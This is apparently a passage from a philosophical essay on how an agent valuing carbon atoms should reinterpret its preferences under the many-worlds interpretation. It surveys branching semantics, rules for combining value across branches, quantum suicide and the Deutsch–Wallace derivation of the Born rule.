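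A definition by role gives each branch a value. If *N* is again the utility of a gram of diamond, the diamond branch gets *N* and the graphite branch gets 0. But before it runs the press, the agent wants to know how much diamond there *will* be, and the definition of carbon doesn't help it interpret "will".

### What "will" means in a branching world

When people interpret an unfamiliar language, they look for a reading on which most of what its speakers say is true. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Wallace (2005), in *Language use in a branching Universe*, asks how words about time work if branching is a physical fact about the universe. If the Everett interpretation is right, the universe was branching before anyone spoke, so everyone who has said "it will rain tomorrow" said it in a branching universe. Saunders argues that ordinary words for the future must therefore always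 have referred to something in that universe.

Butterfield (2012), in *On Time chez Dummett*, explains the readings that Wallace compares. One treats the whole quantum state, with all its branches, as a single possible world. Another treats each branch as a possible world, and counts a prediction as true only if it holds in every branch that develops from the present. Wallace later preferred a version in which a prediction is true or false relative to one branch. Saunders similarly counts "it will be diamond", said in a branch, as true if the gram is diamond later in that branch. The table applies these readings to the press.

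| Said before the press runs | The world is the whole state | Must hold in every branch | Must hold in the speaker's own branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The gram will be diamond" | True | False | True in the diamond branch only |
| "The gram will be graphite" | True | False | True in the graphite branch only |
| "It will be one or the other, but not both" | False | True | True |

People who run such experiments assert the last sentence and decline to assert either of the others. Charity therefore counts against treating the whole state as the world. Butterfield thinks a related principle, humanity, may be better. Under humanity, an interpreter can count speakers as wrong if the mistake can be explained, for instance by their lack of evidence. This seems to weaken the argument where the speakers had never heard of branching, because they had an excellent excuse for believing in a single future.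 Convinced Everettians don't have that excuse, and they talk about their experiments in much the same way.

The old utility function needs a single amount of diamond, and only the reading on which the speaker has its own branch provides one, although the agent doesn't yet know what that amount is. According to *Branching and Uncertainty* (Saunders and Wallace, 2008), this kind of reading gives ordinary sentences much the same truth values whether worlds split or were separate all along.

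Hilary Greaves disagrees. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, she defends the principle that people should expect with certainty whatever they know they will see. On her account, an agent that understands the press should be certain of seeing diamond and certain of seeing graphite, but not of seeing both together. The agent would have nothing to be uncertain about, so it would need some other way to weigh the two futures.

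### Worlds that split and worlds that were always separate

Before the press runs, an agent can be uncertain which branch is its own only if it already has one. Whether it does depends on how worlds with the same past are related. Wilson (2012), in *Everettian quantum mechanics without branching time*, distinguishes two pictures. Overlapping worlds share their early history, so the gram of graphite now on the bench is part of both the world where it becomes diamond and the world where it doesn't. Diverging worlds have no parts in common, so each has its own gram, and the grams are exactly alike until the press runs.

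David Lewis, a philosopher who believed that all possible worlds exist, rejected overlap because it makes wondering about the future senseless. If someone has one future with a sea battle and another without, then "it will be both ways". Wilson adds that hope has the same problem, because a pacifist who belongs equally to both futures has no single outcome to hope for. The same is true of an agent that hopes for diamond.

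The logician Nuel Belnap and his coauthors accept this consequence and explain predictions as commitments. Someone who says that the gram will be diamond commits to being proved right in some futures and wrong in others. Wilson objects that every attitude would then need its own account, and that hoping a team wins tomorrow would be a different kind of state from hoping, before hearing the result, that it won yesterday.

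The mathematics fits either picture. Before the press runs, the state of the electron and the carbon is

$$(0.6\,|\text{up}\rangle+0.8\,|\text{down}\rangle)\,|\text{graphite}\rangle = 0.6\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle+0.8\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{graphite}\rangle$$

The left-hand side of the equation looks like one gram of graphite beside a superposed electron, while the right-hand side looks like two grams, one of which accompanies "up" and will become diamond. Saunders (2021), in *The Everett Interpretation*, asks why the first reading of a similar equation should be the correct one.

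One reason is that the same state can be divided in infinitely many other ways. If the press responded to horizontal spin, the two grams would have weights of 0.98 and 0.02 instead of 0.36 and 0.64, even though nothing on the bench would be different yet. So how the graphite divides today would depend on which machine we use tomorrow. Saunders can accept this because he defines worlds as whole histories, not as states at one moment.

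Saunders also shows that diverging worlds involve no contradiction. In his 2016 paper, he defines one branch vector as part of another if the second is the sum of the first and a vector orthogonal to the first. Branch vectors for different outcomes then have no parts in common. But the agent's state before branching is the sum of its later branches, so it shares parts with all of them. Saunders concludes that the agent may or may not be uncertain, depending on whether "the agent" means its present state or a complete history. He chooses complete histories because they make sense of what people say.

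One compromise lets worlds overlap and treats only agents as complete histories. Wilson argues that this fails for events after an agent's death. Suppose someone will dismantle the carbon agent tonight and run the press tomorrow. The agent's entire history then belongs to both futures, so neither future is the agent's own, yet the agent may care a great deal about tomorrow's gram. Diverging worlds avoid this problem because everything in them is distinct from the beginning.

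*Objective Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Wilson, 2013) builds divergence into a larger theory called indexicalism. In this theory, "actual" works like "here", so each branch is actual only for its own inhabitants, and other branches are other ways things could have gone. A statement corresponds to the set of branches in which it is true, and its probability is the total weight of that set. "How much diamond there will actually be" then means how much there will be in this branch. The agent can keep its old preference word for word, and if Wilson is right about probability, running the press is worth 0.36*N*, as it was under collapse.

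In *Everettian theory as pure wave mechanics plus a no-collapse probability postulate* (2019), the philosopher Paul Tappenden resists this change to Everett's picture and defends the view that observers really split. Since no experiment distinguishes splitting from divergence, an agent that adopts Wilson's theory does so for the sake of its concepts, and can't claim to have discovered that its preference was about one branch.

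### Does it all add up to normality?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the maxim "It all adds up to normality" to mean that a new theory should explain the familiar world without abolishing it. The LessWrong wiki page *Egan's law* traces the maxim to *Quarantine*, by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. The page also describes a weaker version for ethics, in which moral theories should generally end up explaining why people shouldn't eat babies, rather than why they should.

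Yudkowsky (2008), in *Living in Many Worlds*, applies this outlook to the Everett interpretation. Each branch obeys the known laws of physics, strange events remain rare, and a person's choices influence only the future of their own world, so practical decisions should stay much the same. This is good advice for the carbon agent about ordinary presses and diamonds. But Yudkowsky does let the existence of other branches bear on what is valuable, because he also takes many worlds to favour average utilitarianism, which judges a population by its members' average welfare rather than their total welfare.

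The maxim is also easier to defend for observations than for beliefs. In *Adding up to normality*, an online discussion of the maxim, one participant says that a new theory must predict what people have already seen. Another replies that they have often seen a stick bend in a glass of water, though according to a true theory the stick stays straight. Quantum theory has to explain why the agent's camera showed a single gram of diamond, but it doesn't have to imply that the gram was the only one.

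Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, offers a less comforting explanation of why people who believe in many worlds go on living as normal. He imagines a robot that collects spare change and crashes when a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with particle physics. People don't crash when they learn physics, and Dai thinks this is because they never make that replacement. They keep their old ontology and values, and add some rules for consulting the new physics on particular occasions.

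If Dai is right, the fact that physicists' values survive quantum theory is weak evidence that those values have a translation, because most physicists have never needed one. He considers the habit clever but doubts that it would work in some futures, such as one with a huge number of copies of one person. An agent that plans directly with quantum states couldn't rely on it either.

### Three preferences about carbon

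Suppose first that the agent wants carbon in this room. Once the press has run, there is an agent in each branch, and "this room" refers to the room around whichever agent uses the words, even if neither has looked yet, as in Saunders's example of an observer who keeps her eyes closed during a measurement. Each room has a definite count, *N* or 0. Before the press runs, an agent in overlapping worlds has two future rooms that are equally good candidates for "this room", while an agent in diverging worlds has only one, but doesn't know what it will contain. In both cases, the old way of counting carbon applies to every room.

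A preference for carbon in all of reality is harder to interpret. In a one-world theory, "all the carbon there is" and "all the carbon in this world" refer to the same atoms. The principle of charity favours the narrower meaning. If the press fails and the agent writes "no diamond on the bench" in its log, the entry is true of its own branch but would be false if "no diamond" covered every branch. Still, an agent that wanted as much carbon as possible to *exist* could say that it never meant to limit its goal to one branch and just didn't know about the others. Both meanings fit everything it said and did before it learned quantum theory. They lead to different valuations in the graphite branch, where an agent with the narrower goal has gained nothing, while one with the broader goal still values the diamond in other branches.

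The choice between overlapping and diverging worlds matters most for a preference that this very atom survive. Suppose the atom sits in a crystal, where an agent can follow it along a continuous path, and a laser will burn it away if the electron's spin is down. In overlapping worlds, one atom leads to two later ones, one in the crystal and one in a molecule of carbon dioxide. Both have a continuous path back to the original, but they can't both be identical to it, because they aren't identical to each other. The agent can still trace each later atom back to a single past, but needs a new rule for what counts as survival. In diverging worlds, the atom has a single future and the old preference still applies, provided the agent accepts that countless atoms exactly like it were there all along.

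### What charity leaves open

Charity can establish what an agent's words mean, but it leaves open what the agent should care about. Huw Price makes this point in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008), with the slogan "Where goes ontology, there goes possible preference." Decision theory lets agents care about anything real, and on the Everett interpretation the whole quantum state is real. Price considers the reply that theorists may set aside agents with unusual preferences, as they would a classical agent that cared only that something or other happened tomorrow. He answers that the cases differ because classical physics contains one outcome and uncertainty about which it is, whereas the Everett interpretation adds real things for an agent to value.

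Wilson discusses a version of this objection in which God offers to create copies of our solar system in distant parts of the universe. Many ethical theories imply that we have reason to accept if the inhabitants would be reasonably happy. The carbon agent would also accept a distant copy of its diamond, since its old utility counted atoms wherever they were. It isn't obvious why a copy in another branch should count for less. Wilson answers that other branches are alternative possibilities, and that people care about what is true in the actual world. But he recommends classifying branches this way because it makes sense of probability, and the carbon in other branches exists whether or not anyone calls it actual. An agent that cares about all existing carbon has no reason to change its goal because of a definition of "actual".

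A defender of the old preferences could try to rule out such a goal by arguing that a real desire must be one that someone could act on. In a passage that Wilson quotes, Wallace imagines wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body, and doubts that this is a real desire because nobody could act on it. But an agent can act on a desire about carbon in other branches, because its decision before the press runs affects both branches, even though afterwards an agent in the graphite branch can do nothing for the diamond in the other. Suppose the agent can pay for a better press that makes diamond with weight 0.9 instead of 0.36. An agent that wants a gram of diamond in its own branch has a reason to pay, while one that only wants some branch of substantial weight to contain a gram will keep the old press.

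## Rival rules for combining value across branches

The carbon agent's old utility function assigns *N* (the number of atoms in a gram of diamond) to the diamond branch and 0 to the graphite branch, but it doesn't assign a value to the two branches together. To decide whether to run the press, the agent needs a rule that combines these values, and perhaps the branches' weights, into one number.

The old utility constrains this rule only for states with a definite count. If *C* is the operator for the count of bonded carbon, a state with *C*ψ = *c*ψ must have the value *c*. Infinitely many rules meet this condition. For any number *k*, one of them is

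$$V_k(\psi)=\langle C\rangle-\frac{k}{N}\left(\langle C^2\rangle-\langle C\rangle^2\right)$$

The part in brackets is the variance of the count, which is zero exactly when the count is definite. An agent with *k* = 0 values a state at its expected count. A positive *k* means the agent dislikes differences between branches, and a negative *k* means it likes them. For the press, the variance is 0.36 × 0.64 × *N*², so the value is 0.36*N* − 0.23*kN*. With *k* = 1 this is about 0.13*N*, the same as under the rule *p*²*N*. If the alternative is a fifth of a gram for certain, the agent runs the press when *k* is below about 0.69 and takes the certain amount when *k* is higher. The agent's past attitude to gambles might suggest *k* = 0, but that attitude may not carry over to the press, which has two results instead of the one that an ordinary gamble has.

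### Utility as an operator

The rule is linear when *k* = 0. The agent represents its utility by a self-adjoint operator *U* and maximises the expectation ⟨ψ|*U*|ψ⟩. If the carbon is entangled with its surroundings, the agent uses the reduced density matrix ρ and calculates Tr(*U*ρ), where Tr (the trace) sums a matrix's diagonal entries. For the press this gives 0.36*N*.

Decision theorists have worked out similar rules for choices about quantum systems. *Quantum rational preferences and desirability* (2016) ranks gambles by a trace of this form. *Dynamic consistency of expected utility under non-classical (quantum) uncertainty* (2017) represents each gamble by an operator and the agent's beliefs by a density matrix. A gamble's value always lies between its lowest and highest payoffs. However, linearity across different measurements is a substantive assumption. The 2016 paper points out that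 an earlier system of this kind needed an extra axiom to connect gambles on different measurements.

An agent can maximise the expectation of *U* without supposing that one outcome happens instead of another, so the rule is coherent even if every outcome occurs. But it does not explain how an agent that began without quantum theory would find its operator. Matching the old values on average is not enough. Take

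$$U=C+\lambda\big(|\text{diamond}\rangle\langle\text{graphite}|+|\text{graphite}\rangle\langle\text{diamond}|\big)$$

For any number λ, the expectation of this operator is still *N* for diamond and 0 for graphite. For the unentangled superposition 0.6|diamond⟩ + 0.8|graphite⟩, it is 0.36*N* + 0.96λ. The extra term makes no difference after decoherence, because it depends on the interference that decoherence removes. The agent can also exclude it by requiring every state with a definite count to have a definite utility equal to that count, so that *U*ψ = *c*ψ whenever *C*ψ = *c*ψ. Every state is a sum of states with definite counts, so this requirement leaves only *U* = *C*.

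The carbon agent already has the operator *C* because its old goal was about positions, whereas an agent that counted souls would have no operator to start from.

### Average utility and the utility of the average

Unlike the carbon agent, which values every extra atom equally, many agents value each extra tonne less than the one before, and they have a further choice to make. Suppose an agent's old utility for *x* tonnes of diamond is √*x*, and a machine makes 100 tonnes in one branch and none in another, with each branch having weight ½.

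The agent could average the utilities of the two branches, which gives ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as 25 tonnes for certain. It could instead average the amounts first and then apply its utility function, which gives √50, or about 7.1. If someone offers it 36 tonnes for certain, which has a utility of 6, it should accept under the first rule and use the machine under the second.

Both rules give the same value as the old utility whenever the amount of diamond is definite. Averaging the utilities makes sense if extra diamond matters less because the people in a branch already have plenty, since diamond in one branch is no use to people in another. Averaging the amounts makes sense if the agent cares about the total amount of diamond in all of reality and treats branch weight as a measure of quantity. The old goal didn't distinguish these reasons because both lead to the same utility in a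 single world.

### Three machines and five rules

The choice of rule matters even for an agent that values every tonne equally. Suppose the carbon agent can use one of three machines:

- S makes 10 tonnes of diamond for certain.
- R makes 30 tonnes in a branch of weight 0.1 and none in a branch of weight 0.9.
- B makes 9 tonnes in each of four branches, each with weight 0.25.

| Rule | S | R | B | Best machine |
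|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 10 | 3 | 9 | S |
| Unweighted sum | 10 | 30 | 36 | B |
| Unweighted average | 10 | 15 | 9 | R |
| Minimum over branches | 10 | 0 | 9 | S |
| Maximum over branches | 10 | 30 | 9 | R |

All five rules give the old utility for a single branch, but each machine ranks best under at least one of them.

The branch counts in this example are stipulated, because decoherence does not fix an exact number. If the agent describes S as five branches with 10 tonnes in each, the unweighted sum for S rises to 50 and S ranks above B. If the agent divides R into ten branches of equal weight, the unweighted average for R falls from 15 to 3. The weighted average stays the same however finely the agent divides the branches.

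David Wallace defends ignoring the number of branches by assuming branching indifference, meaning that an agent does not care about branching that leaves every reward unchanged. In a passage that Mandolesi quotes, Wallace argues that nobody could act on a preference about branching itself, because branching is uncontrollable and happens all the time. This is a good reason to reject the unweighted sum and the unweighted average, but a weaker reason to reject the minimum and the maximum, which do not change when a branch splits into several with the same amount of carbon.

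Price makes a similar point about treating branches equally. He cites Peter Lewis's distinction between an Average Rule and a Sum Rule, from *Probability in Everettian quantum mechanics* (2005), and separates two kinds of egalitarianism. Naive Counting gives each of *n* branches a weight of 1/*n*, so it fails if there is no definite *n*. Outcome Egalitarianism gives every outcome that occurs the same kind of claim to be considered, without comparing outcomes numerically. It doesn't require a definite number of branches, but it gives the agent little help in choosing between the machines.

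The minimum and the maximum have a different weakness, because they count every branch, however small its weight. Real machines can fail, and atoms can end up in unlikely places, so each machine leads to some branch with no diamond and some branch with a great deal. The minimum is then zero for all three machines, and the maximum may hardly differ between them. The agent could ignore amounts whose total weight is below a cutoff, but the old utility doesn't include one, and the choice can change the result. A cutoff of 0.05 leaves the table's entries unchanged, while a cutoff of 0.2 excludes the 30 tonnes, so that the maximum favours S.

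### Wanting at least one to exist

Many-worlds changes a preference that at least one object of some kind should exist more than it changes a preference about amounts. In a single world, an agent that wanted at least one perfect ten-tonne diamond would have to make or find it. In the interview *David Wallace on the many-worlds theory of quantum mechanics and its implications* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Wallace says that anything with a quantum probability above zero happens in some branch. If somebody rolls a die a million times, there is a branch in which it shows six every time. If random motion gives the diamond any probability above zero, at least one branch contains it whatever the agent does.

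The goal is then already satisfied, so it gives the agent no reason to act. No action can satisfy the opposite preference, that no such object should ever exist. Neither result applies to everything imaginable. Wallace says that no branch contains a person who flies like Superman, because that would violate the laws of physics. He leaves open whether the electron's charge varies between branches, since physicists don't yet know whether it is fundamental.

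The agent can avoid triviality by wanting the object to exist in its own branch. The linear rule then assigns a utility equal to the total weight of the branches that contain at least one such object, and the agent can increase that weight by building a better machine. The agent could also want the object to exist in branches with a total weight of at least some threshold, such as 0.4.

This last preference can make an agent randomise. Suppose the agent has two presses and knows that exactly one works, but not which. If it picks one, there is an even chance that nearly all of its later branches contain a gram of diamond or that nearly none do. If it instead chooses by measuring an electron with equal amplitudes for the two outcomes, branches with a total weight of about one half will contain diamond whichever press works. The expected weighted amount is *N*/2 in both cases, but randomising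 raises the chance of reaching the 0.4 threshold from one half to almost one. An agent that wanted diamond in branches of some weight, however small, would gain almost nothing from randomising, since unlikely events would already have led to each press being used in some branch.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin gives a more ordinary example of a preference across branches, reported in O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025). Maudlin imagines a student who wants to study both physics and history full-time and flips a quantum coin, so that one successor studies physics and the other studies history. O'Brien doubts that this would satisfy the student, because each successor misses one subject. This reply is fair if the student wanted to have both experiences. It would not apply to an agent that wanted one piece of carbon to become both a diamond sculpture and a graphite one,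 and did not mind that nobody would ever see the two together.

Preferences of this sort also make it harder to learn from experience. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) takes up Price's point that agents may care about the whole branching structure. It argues that a method of forming beliefs based on preferences about single branches will not reveal the truth about that structure. An agent can check whether its own bench has diamond on it, but it has to use theory to infer what is in the other branches.

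### Quantum suicide

The best-known alternative to the weighted average concerns a person's own survival. In a thought experiment called quantum suicide, a device either kills someone instantly or does nothing, depending on a quantum measurement. O'Brien traces the argument to the physicist Euan Squires, who noted that the person survives in one branch and that nobody experiences being dead in the other. Squires concluded that the person should always expect to survive. Max Tegmark accepts this conclusion, while the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and Wallace reject it.

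As a rule for valuing futures, the argument replaces the weighted average over all branches with an average over the set *A* of branches in which the agent is alive:

$$V_A=\frac{\sum_{i\in A}w_i\,u_i}{\sum_{i\in A}w_i}$$

Here *w* is the weight of a branch and *u* its utility. If machine R also destroys the carbon agent in the branch where it makes no diamond, the value of R rises from 3 to 30, although there is no more diamond than before. The carbon agent has no reason to adopt this rule, because its old utility counts carbon whether or not the agent is there. Only an agent that cares about its own experience could have a reason to adopt it.

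Opponents deny that such an agent should ignore the branches where it dies. Carroll argues that many people find the prospect of sudden oblivion upsetting in itself, and that branches containing it are as real as the others. Since two future selves are different people, one self's good fortune doesn't compensate the other for its loss. Papineau points out that people can reasonably care about what they will never experience, such as the state of a garden after their death. He also objects to what he calls premature renormalisation, which treats survival as certain beforehand because a survivor can be certain of it afterwards.

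O'Brien answers that Papineau assumes what is in dispute, because both outcomes occur in the Everett interpretation and nothing in the physics establishes that survival had an objective probability of one half. He separates the question of what will happen from the question of where one should expect to find oneself. The second question considers only branches where one has a successor, much as asking what home one could give a child considers only futures with a child. Wallace objects that if we can't expect oblivion because we can't experience it, we shouldn't expect death in a single world either. O'Brien replies that experience continues in another branch only if there are many worlds.

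He also thinks the Deutsch–Wallace proof, which is meant to show that a rational agent must use branch weights, cannot settle this dispute. The proof starts from a set of rewards, and the disagreement is about whether oblivion belongs in that set for an agent that cares only about its own experience. This seems right, but it means the argument for expecting survival is a proposal about what to value, and anyone who values not dying can reject it without making a mistake about physics.

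O'Brien then argues that people would come to accept the proposal if they lived with it. In his story, a new kind of fusion reactor has supplied the world's energy for more than twenty years when physicists discover that it should trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of space that spreads at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches. According to their theory, everyone should expect to die within five minutes. Yet people survive, and over the years they stop worrying and leave the reactors on. The story is a plausible account of what survivors might feel, but it is weak support for their attitude because it considers only the branches in which people survived, as the disputed rule requires. O'Brien himself notes that the vast majority of successors are dead and have no preferences.

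A separate dispute is over whether survival would be evidence for many worlds. Papineau says it would not, because many worlds guarantees that someone survives but makes it no more likely that *this* person does. O'Brien compares this with Roger White's argument that a multiverse doesn't explain why the constants of physics are friendly to life, because other universes don't make it more likely that *this* one supports life. O'Brien argues that anyone who agrees with Papineau must also reject multiverse explanations of the constants and accept facts about personal identity beyond physical and psychological ones, two commitments that many Everettians want to avoid.

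Nobody in this debate offers a reason to try the experiment. O'Brien restricts his argument to idealised cases in which death is immediate, and to value that comes from a person's own experience. Real injuries can take time to kill or leave people alive but badly hurt, and others grieve in every branch where the person dies.

### Do later times matter more?

Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, argued in *Many-worlds implies the future matters more* (2012) that it is better to take a chocolate break in two hours than in one, because branching will by then have produced many more versions of the person to enjoy it. He concluded that people should make large sacrifices for the future and that donors should favour charities with effects far in the future.

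*Ethics in Many Worlds* illustrates the argument with a choice between a five-hour spa visit today and a two-hour visit in ten days. The argument favors the later visit because, if every world splits in two each day, there will be 1,024 copies of the visitor by then, with 2,048 hours of enjoyment between them. It favors having dental work today, since half an hour in the chair in ten days would add up to 512 hours of discomfort. The argument seems to work even for someone who doubts many worlds, since at a credence of 1 percent the later spa visit still has an expected total of about 22 hours.

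Kaufman added a note on the day he published, saying that a comment by Mitchell Porter had shown him his mistake. The calculation adds up branches without weighting them, so the result depends on how many there are, which quantum theory does not specify. Experiments show only how often outcomes occur relative to one another. One could add any law about the absolute number of worlds without changing any prediction, and the supposed value of waiting would depend entirely on that law. If the branches are weighted, each of the 1,024 copies counts for 1/1,024 and the later visit is worth two hours.

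*Ethics in Many Worlds* questions whether branch weights should matter morally. A person in a branch of tiny weight feels things no less strongly, and nobody thinks today's pain matters less because today's branch is a tiny part of yesterday's. One reader answers that weight is a way of counting experiences, not a feature of any one experience, just as utilitarians multiply the value of an experience by the number of people who have it. The falling weight of an agent's own branch also doesn't change how its options compare, because the weight of everything it can still affect has shrunk by the same factor.

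*Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications* (Vinding 2018) gives another reply. Vinding quotes Tegmark's view that the number of distinguishable universes is finite and does not grow, and suggests picturing the worlds as strands of a rope instead of branches of a tree. If people who later lead different lives were separate all along, nothing new comes into existence when their lives diverge. This reply assumes that worlds diverge rather than overlap, whereas the reply from weights works in both cases.

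### Lives in low-weight branches

Some writers hold that people in low-weight branches should count in full. In a passage that Vinding quotes, the philosopher David Pearce argues that drivers should be "ultracautious", to minimise the number of branches in which they injure anyone. Price argues that in a single world, we discount an unlikely injury because we are confident that it will not exist, but on the Everett interpretation it does exist, and low-weight pain is still real pain. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Hilary Greaves recommends that people care about their future branches in proportion to weight. Price thinks she still has to explain why weight should reduce concern for someone who certainly exists.

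Vinding replies that caution also causes harm. An ambulance that travels at walking pace injures fewer pedestrians but arrives too late for more patients, and both kinds of harm occur in some branches. He also argues that an agent should minimise expected suffering whether there is one world or many. A sufficiently large universe would contain distant copies of us who suffer every unlikely accident, so many-worlds physics gives no new reason for caution to anyone who already believes in such a universe.

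These replies show that Pearce's advice does not follow from caring about everyone in every branch. They don't explain why the weights should measure how much suffering there is, which is what Price wants to know. However, it is hard to make a usable rule that counts low-weight lives in full. The number of branches with an injury is not definite, and every way of driving leads to an injury somewhere. An agent who tries to compare how much of reality contains injuries needs some measure of quantity, and weight is the obvious candidate.

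The difficulty is sharper under the "Ignore-Copies" view described in *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*. On this view, running an exact copy of a happy experience on a second computer adds no happiness, because the number of physical copies is not well defined. The article sees a tension with many worlds, since someone who holds this view needs a reason to care whether a happy experience occurs with a weight of 0.9 or 0.1 when the same experience exists either way. The carbon agent avoids this problem because it always counted a second identical diamond.

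### Does weighting leave conduct unchanged?

If an agent averages utility across branches by weight, its calculations are the same as in one world with the corresponding probabilities. This supports Yudkowsky's view that practical decisions should stay much the same. *Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* (2024) agrees. It argues that branch counting leads to absurdity, because a quantum experiment that only made a device beep or stay silent would then double all the value in the world.

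Wallace mostly agrees too, but he told Wiblin and Harris that maximising expected utility does not determine the utility function. Someone who once drove drunk without an accident might learn about many worlds, think of the branches where somebody died, and assign such outcomes a much more negative utility. Wallace is inclined to think that anyone who had thought clearly about small chances of disaster should already have been very worried. He adds that if the Everett interpretation is true, it always was, so people who acted on probabilities were acting on branch weights without knowing it. This explains why old habits keep working, but it does not show that an agent would endorse them after learning that all the outcomes exist.

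Pruss (2021) argues, much more radically, that total reality is the same whatever we do, so preventing an evil only changes which branch we inhabit, and the part of ethics concerned with consequences collapses. But the weights can depend on what an agent decides. If the carbon agent buys a press that makes diamond with weight 0.9 instead of 0.36, the total state contains more diamond by weight. Pruss would be right if every decision went each way with weights that no reasoning could affect. Wallace thinks considered decisions are not like this. He expects that there is no branch in which he decided to shoot someone that morning, except through freak events in his neurons, which he would not call decisions. The total state still follows deterministically from earlier states, just as it would in a deterministic world with one history.

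*Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse* suggests that many worlds should change attitudes even if it leaves decisions unchanged. A person who regrets giving up one good option for another, or who becomes seriously ill, may find comfort in the branches where things went differently. A commenter objects that if many worlds leaves decisions unchanged, it should leave attitudes unchanged too. Moreover, a person who takes comfort in better branches has the same reason to be troubled by worse ones. Such a person also has preferences about branches other than their own, so they cannot assume that their decisions will stay the same.

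Weighting branches therefore preserves ordinary behavior only if an agent has a reason to use the weights. David Deutsch and Wallace argue that rationality provides one, while Adlam and Barandes argue in *Against Many Worlds* (2026) that no attempt to obtain the Born rule from many worlds can succeed.

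## The Deutsch–Wallace argument for weighting branches by the Born rule

Deutsch (1999) argues in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* that an agent who knows only the non-probabilistic part of quantum theory can work out that it should use the Born rule. The agent knows how states change and that measuring a quantity with a definite value yields that value. Deutsch adds some principles of rational choice that do not mention probability, and concludes that the agent will choose between bets on measurements as if each outcome had a probability equal to its squared amplitude. He takes this to be what the Born rule means.

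His key step concerns two outcomes with equal amplitudes. Suppose a bet has a payoff of *x*₁ if an electron's spin is up and *x*₂ if it is down, and let *V* be the payoff that the agent would accept for certain in place of the bet. Deutsch considers agents whose utilities add, so that two payoffs together are worth their sum. Taking *x*₁ + *x*₂ away from both payoffs therefore lowers the value of the bet to *V* − *x*₁ − *x*₂. The agent now gets −*x*₂ for up and −*x*₁ for down. Someone on the other side of the original bet would get the same two payoffs, but with up and down exchanged. Deutsch assumes that the two sides of a bet have opposite values, so the new bet is also worth −*V*. Hence

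$$V-x_1-x_2=-V,\qquad V=\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

A bet that gives the carbon agent either a gram of diamond (worth *N*) or nothing is then worth *N*/2, and the calculation uses no probabilities.

The argument works only if exchanging up and down makes no difference, and most commentators thought that Deutsch's proof skipped steps of this kind. Wallace (2002), in *Everettian Rationality*, replied that Deutsch had tacitly assumed the Everett interpretation, and that his proof essentially succeeds once this assumption is made explicit. The proof also relies on what Wallace calls measurement neutrality, the premise that only the state, the measured quantity and the payoffs matter to the agent. Physicists usually justify this premise with the Born rule, which would make the proof circular. Wallace (2005), in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood*, therefore replaced the premise with an argument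 about erasing the results of measurements. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, developed that argument into a formal proof from ten axioms.

### The decision problem

Preparing an electron, measuring its spin and running the press are all physical processes, so a single unitary transformation can represent the whole sequence. A unitary transformation is a linear change of the state that preserves the length of every vector and the angles between vectors, as evolution under the Schrödinger equation does. Wallace calls the transformations available to an agent acts. He writes $U\succ^{\psi}V$ if an agent whose branch is in state ψ prefers act *U* to act *V*. The agent believes the Everett interpretation and knows ψ, although in practice it only needs to know the squared amplitudes of the outcomes. Its preferences concern what it would choose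 if it had the option, so they can cover acts it never gets the chance to perform, which may be most of them. Wallace leaves out acts that would make branches merge, since nobody inside a single branch could perform them.

Decoherence supplies the macrostates. Each macrostate is a set of quantum states (a subspace) that are alike for the agent's purposes, and different macrostates are orthogonal. A reward is a larger set made up of macrostates among which the agent has no preference. For the carbon agent, one reward contains every macrostate with a gram of diamond on the bench, whatever the electron's spin and wherever the dust in the room has settled. Another contains every macrostate with a gram of graphite on the bench.

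Let $\Pi_r$ be the projection that keeps the part of a state that lies in reward *r*. If ψ has length one, the weight of *r* after act *U* is

$$w_r=\|\Pi_r U\psi\|^2$$

For the press, diamond has a weight of 0.36 and graphite 0.64. Wallace aims to prove that a rational agent must treat these weights as probabilities.

### Which acts are available

Four of the axioms, which Wallace calls axioms of richness, ensure that the agent has enough acts to compare.

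Reward availability means that the agent can bring about any reward in any macrostate. Wallace defends this by arguing that one can always hand somebody an envelope of cash. In the same way, someone can always put a gram of diamond on the bench.

Under branching availability, the agent can split its branch into several with any relative weights, without changing the reward. It does this by preparing a particle in a suitable state and measuring it.

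The erasure axiom concerns two states with the same reward, such as a gram of diamond beside a record that reads either "up" or "down". It requires a pair of acts, one for each state, that lead to exactly the same final state. Wallace imagines an agent that throws away the measured particle without keeping a record of the result. Wallace argues that because the agent can't control the microscopic details of the erasure, if one form of erasure is available, all of them are, and some pair of them will end in the same state. Mandolesi adds a condition that Wallace omitted. The two state vectors must have the same length, because no unitary transformation can change a vector's length. The agent can therefore erase any difference between two branches with the same reward, except a difference in weight.

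According to problem continuity, if an act is available, so is every sufficiently similar act. The argument for this is that no physical agent can act with perfect precision.

### What rational preferences must be like

The other six axioms restrict the agent's preferences. Ordering requires the agent to rank all available acts, with ties allowed. The ranking must be transitive, so if the agent prefers *U* to *V* and *V* to *W*, it must prefer *U* to *W*. Wallace argues that, apart from a few artificial cases, an agent without such a ranking could not form coherent preferences to act on.

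Diachronic consistency requires that if, after act *U*, the agent's future self in every branch would rather do one thing than another, then the agent must prefer, before *U*, that they do it. Wallace defends this on the grounds that plans take time to carry out. Someone who asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine expects a conflict with their later self, but people manage such conflicts because they are rare. Everettian agents branch constantly, so if branching itself produced such conflicts, no agent could follow a plan.

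Microstate indifference means that the agent doesn't care which state within a macrostate it ends up in. (Wallace calls this axiom "macrostate indifference" in the formal part of his paper.) The axiom is close to a definition, because an agent that did care would need narrower macrostates.

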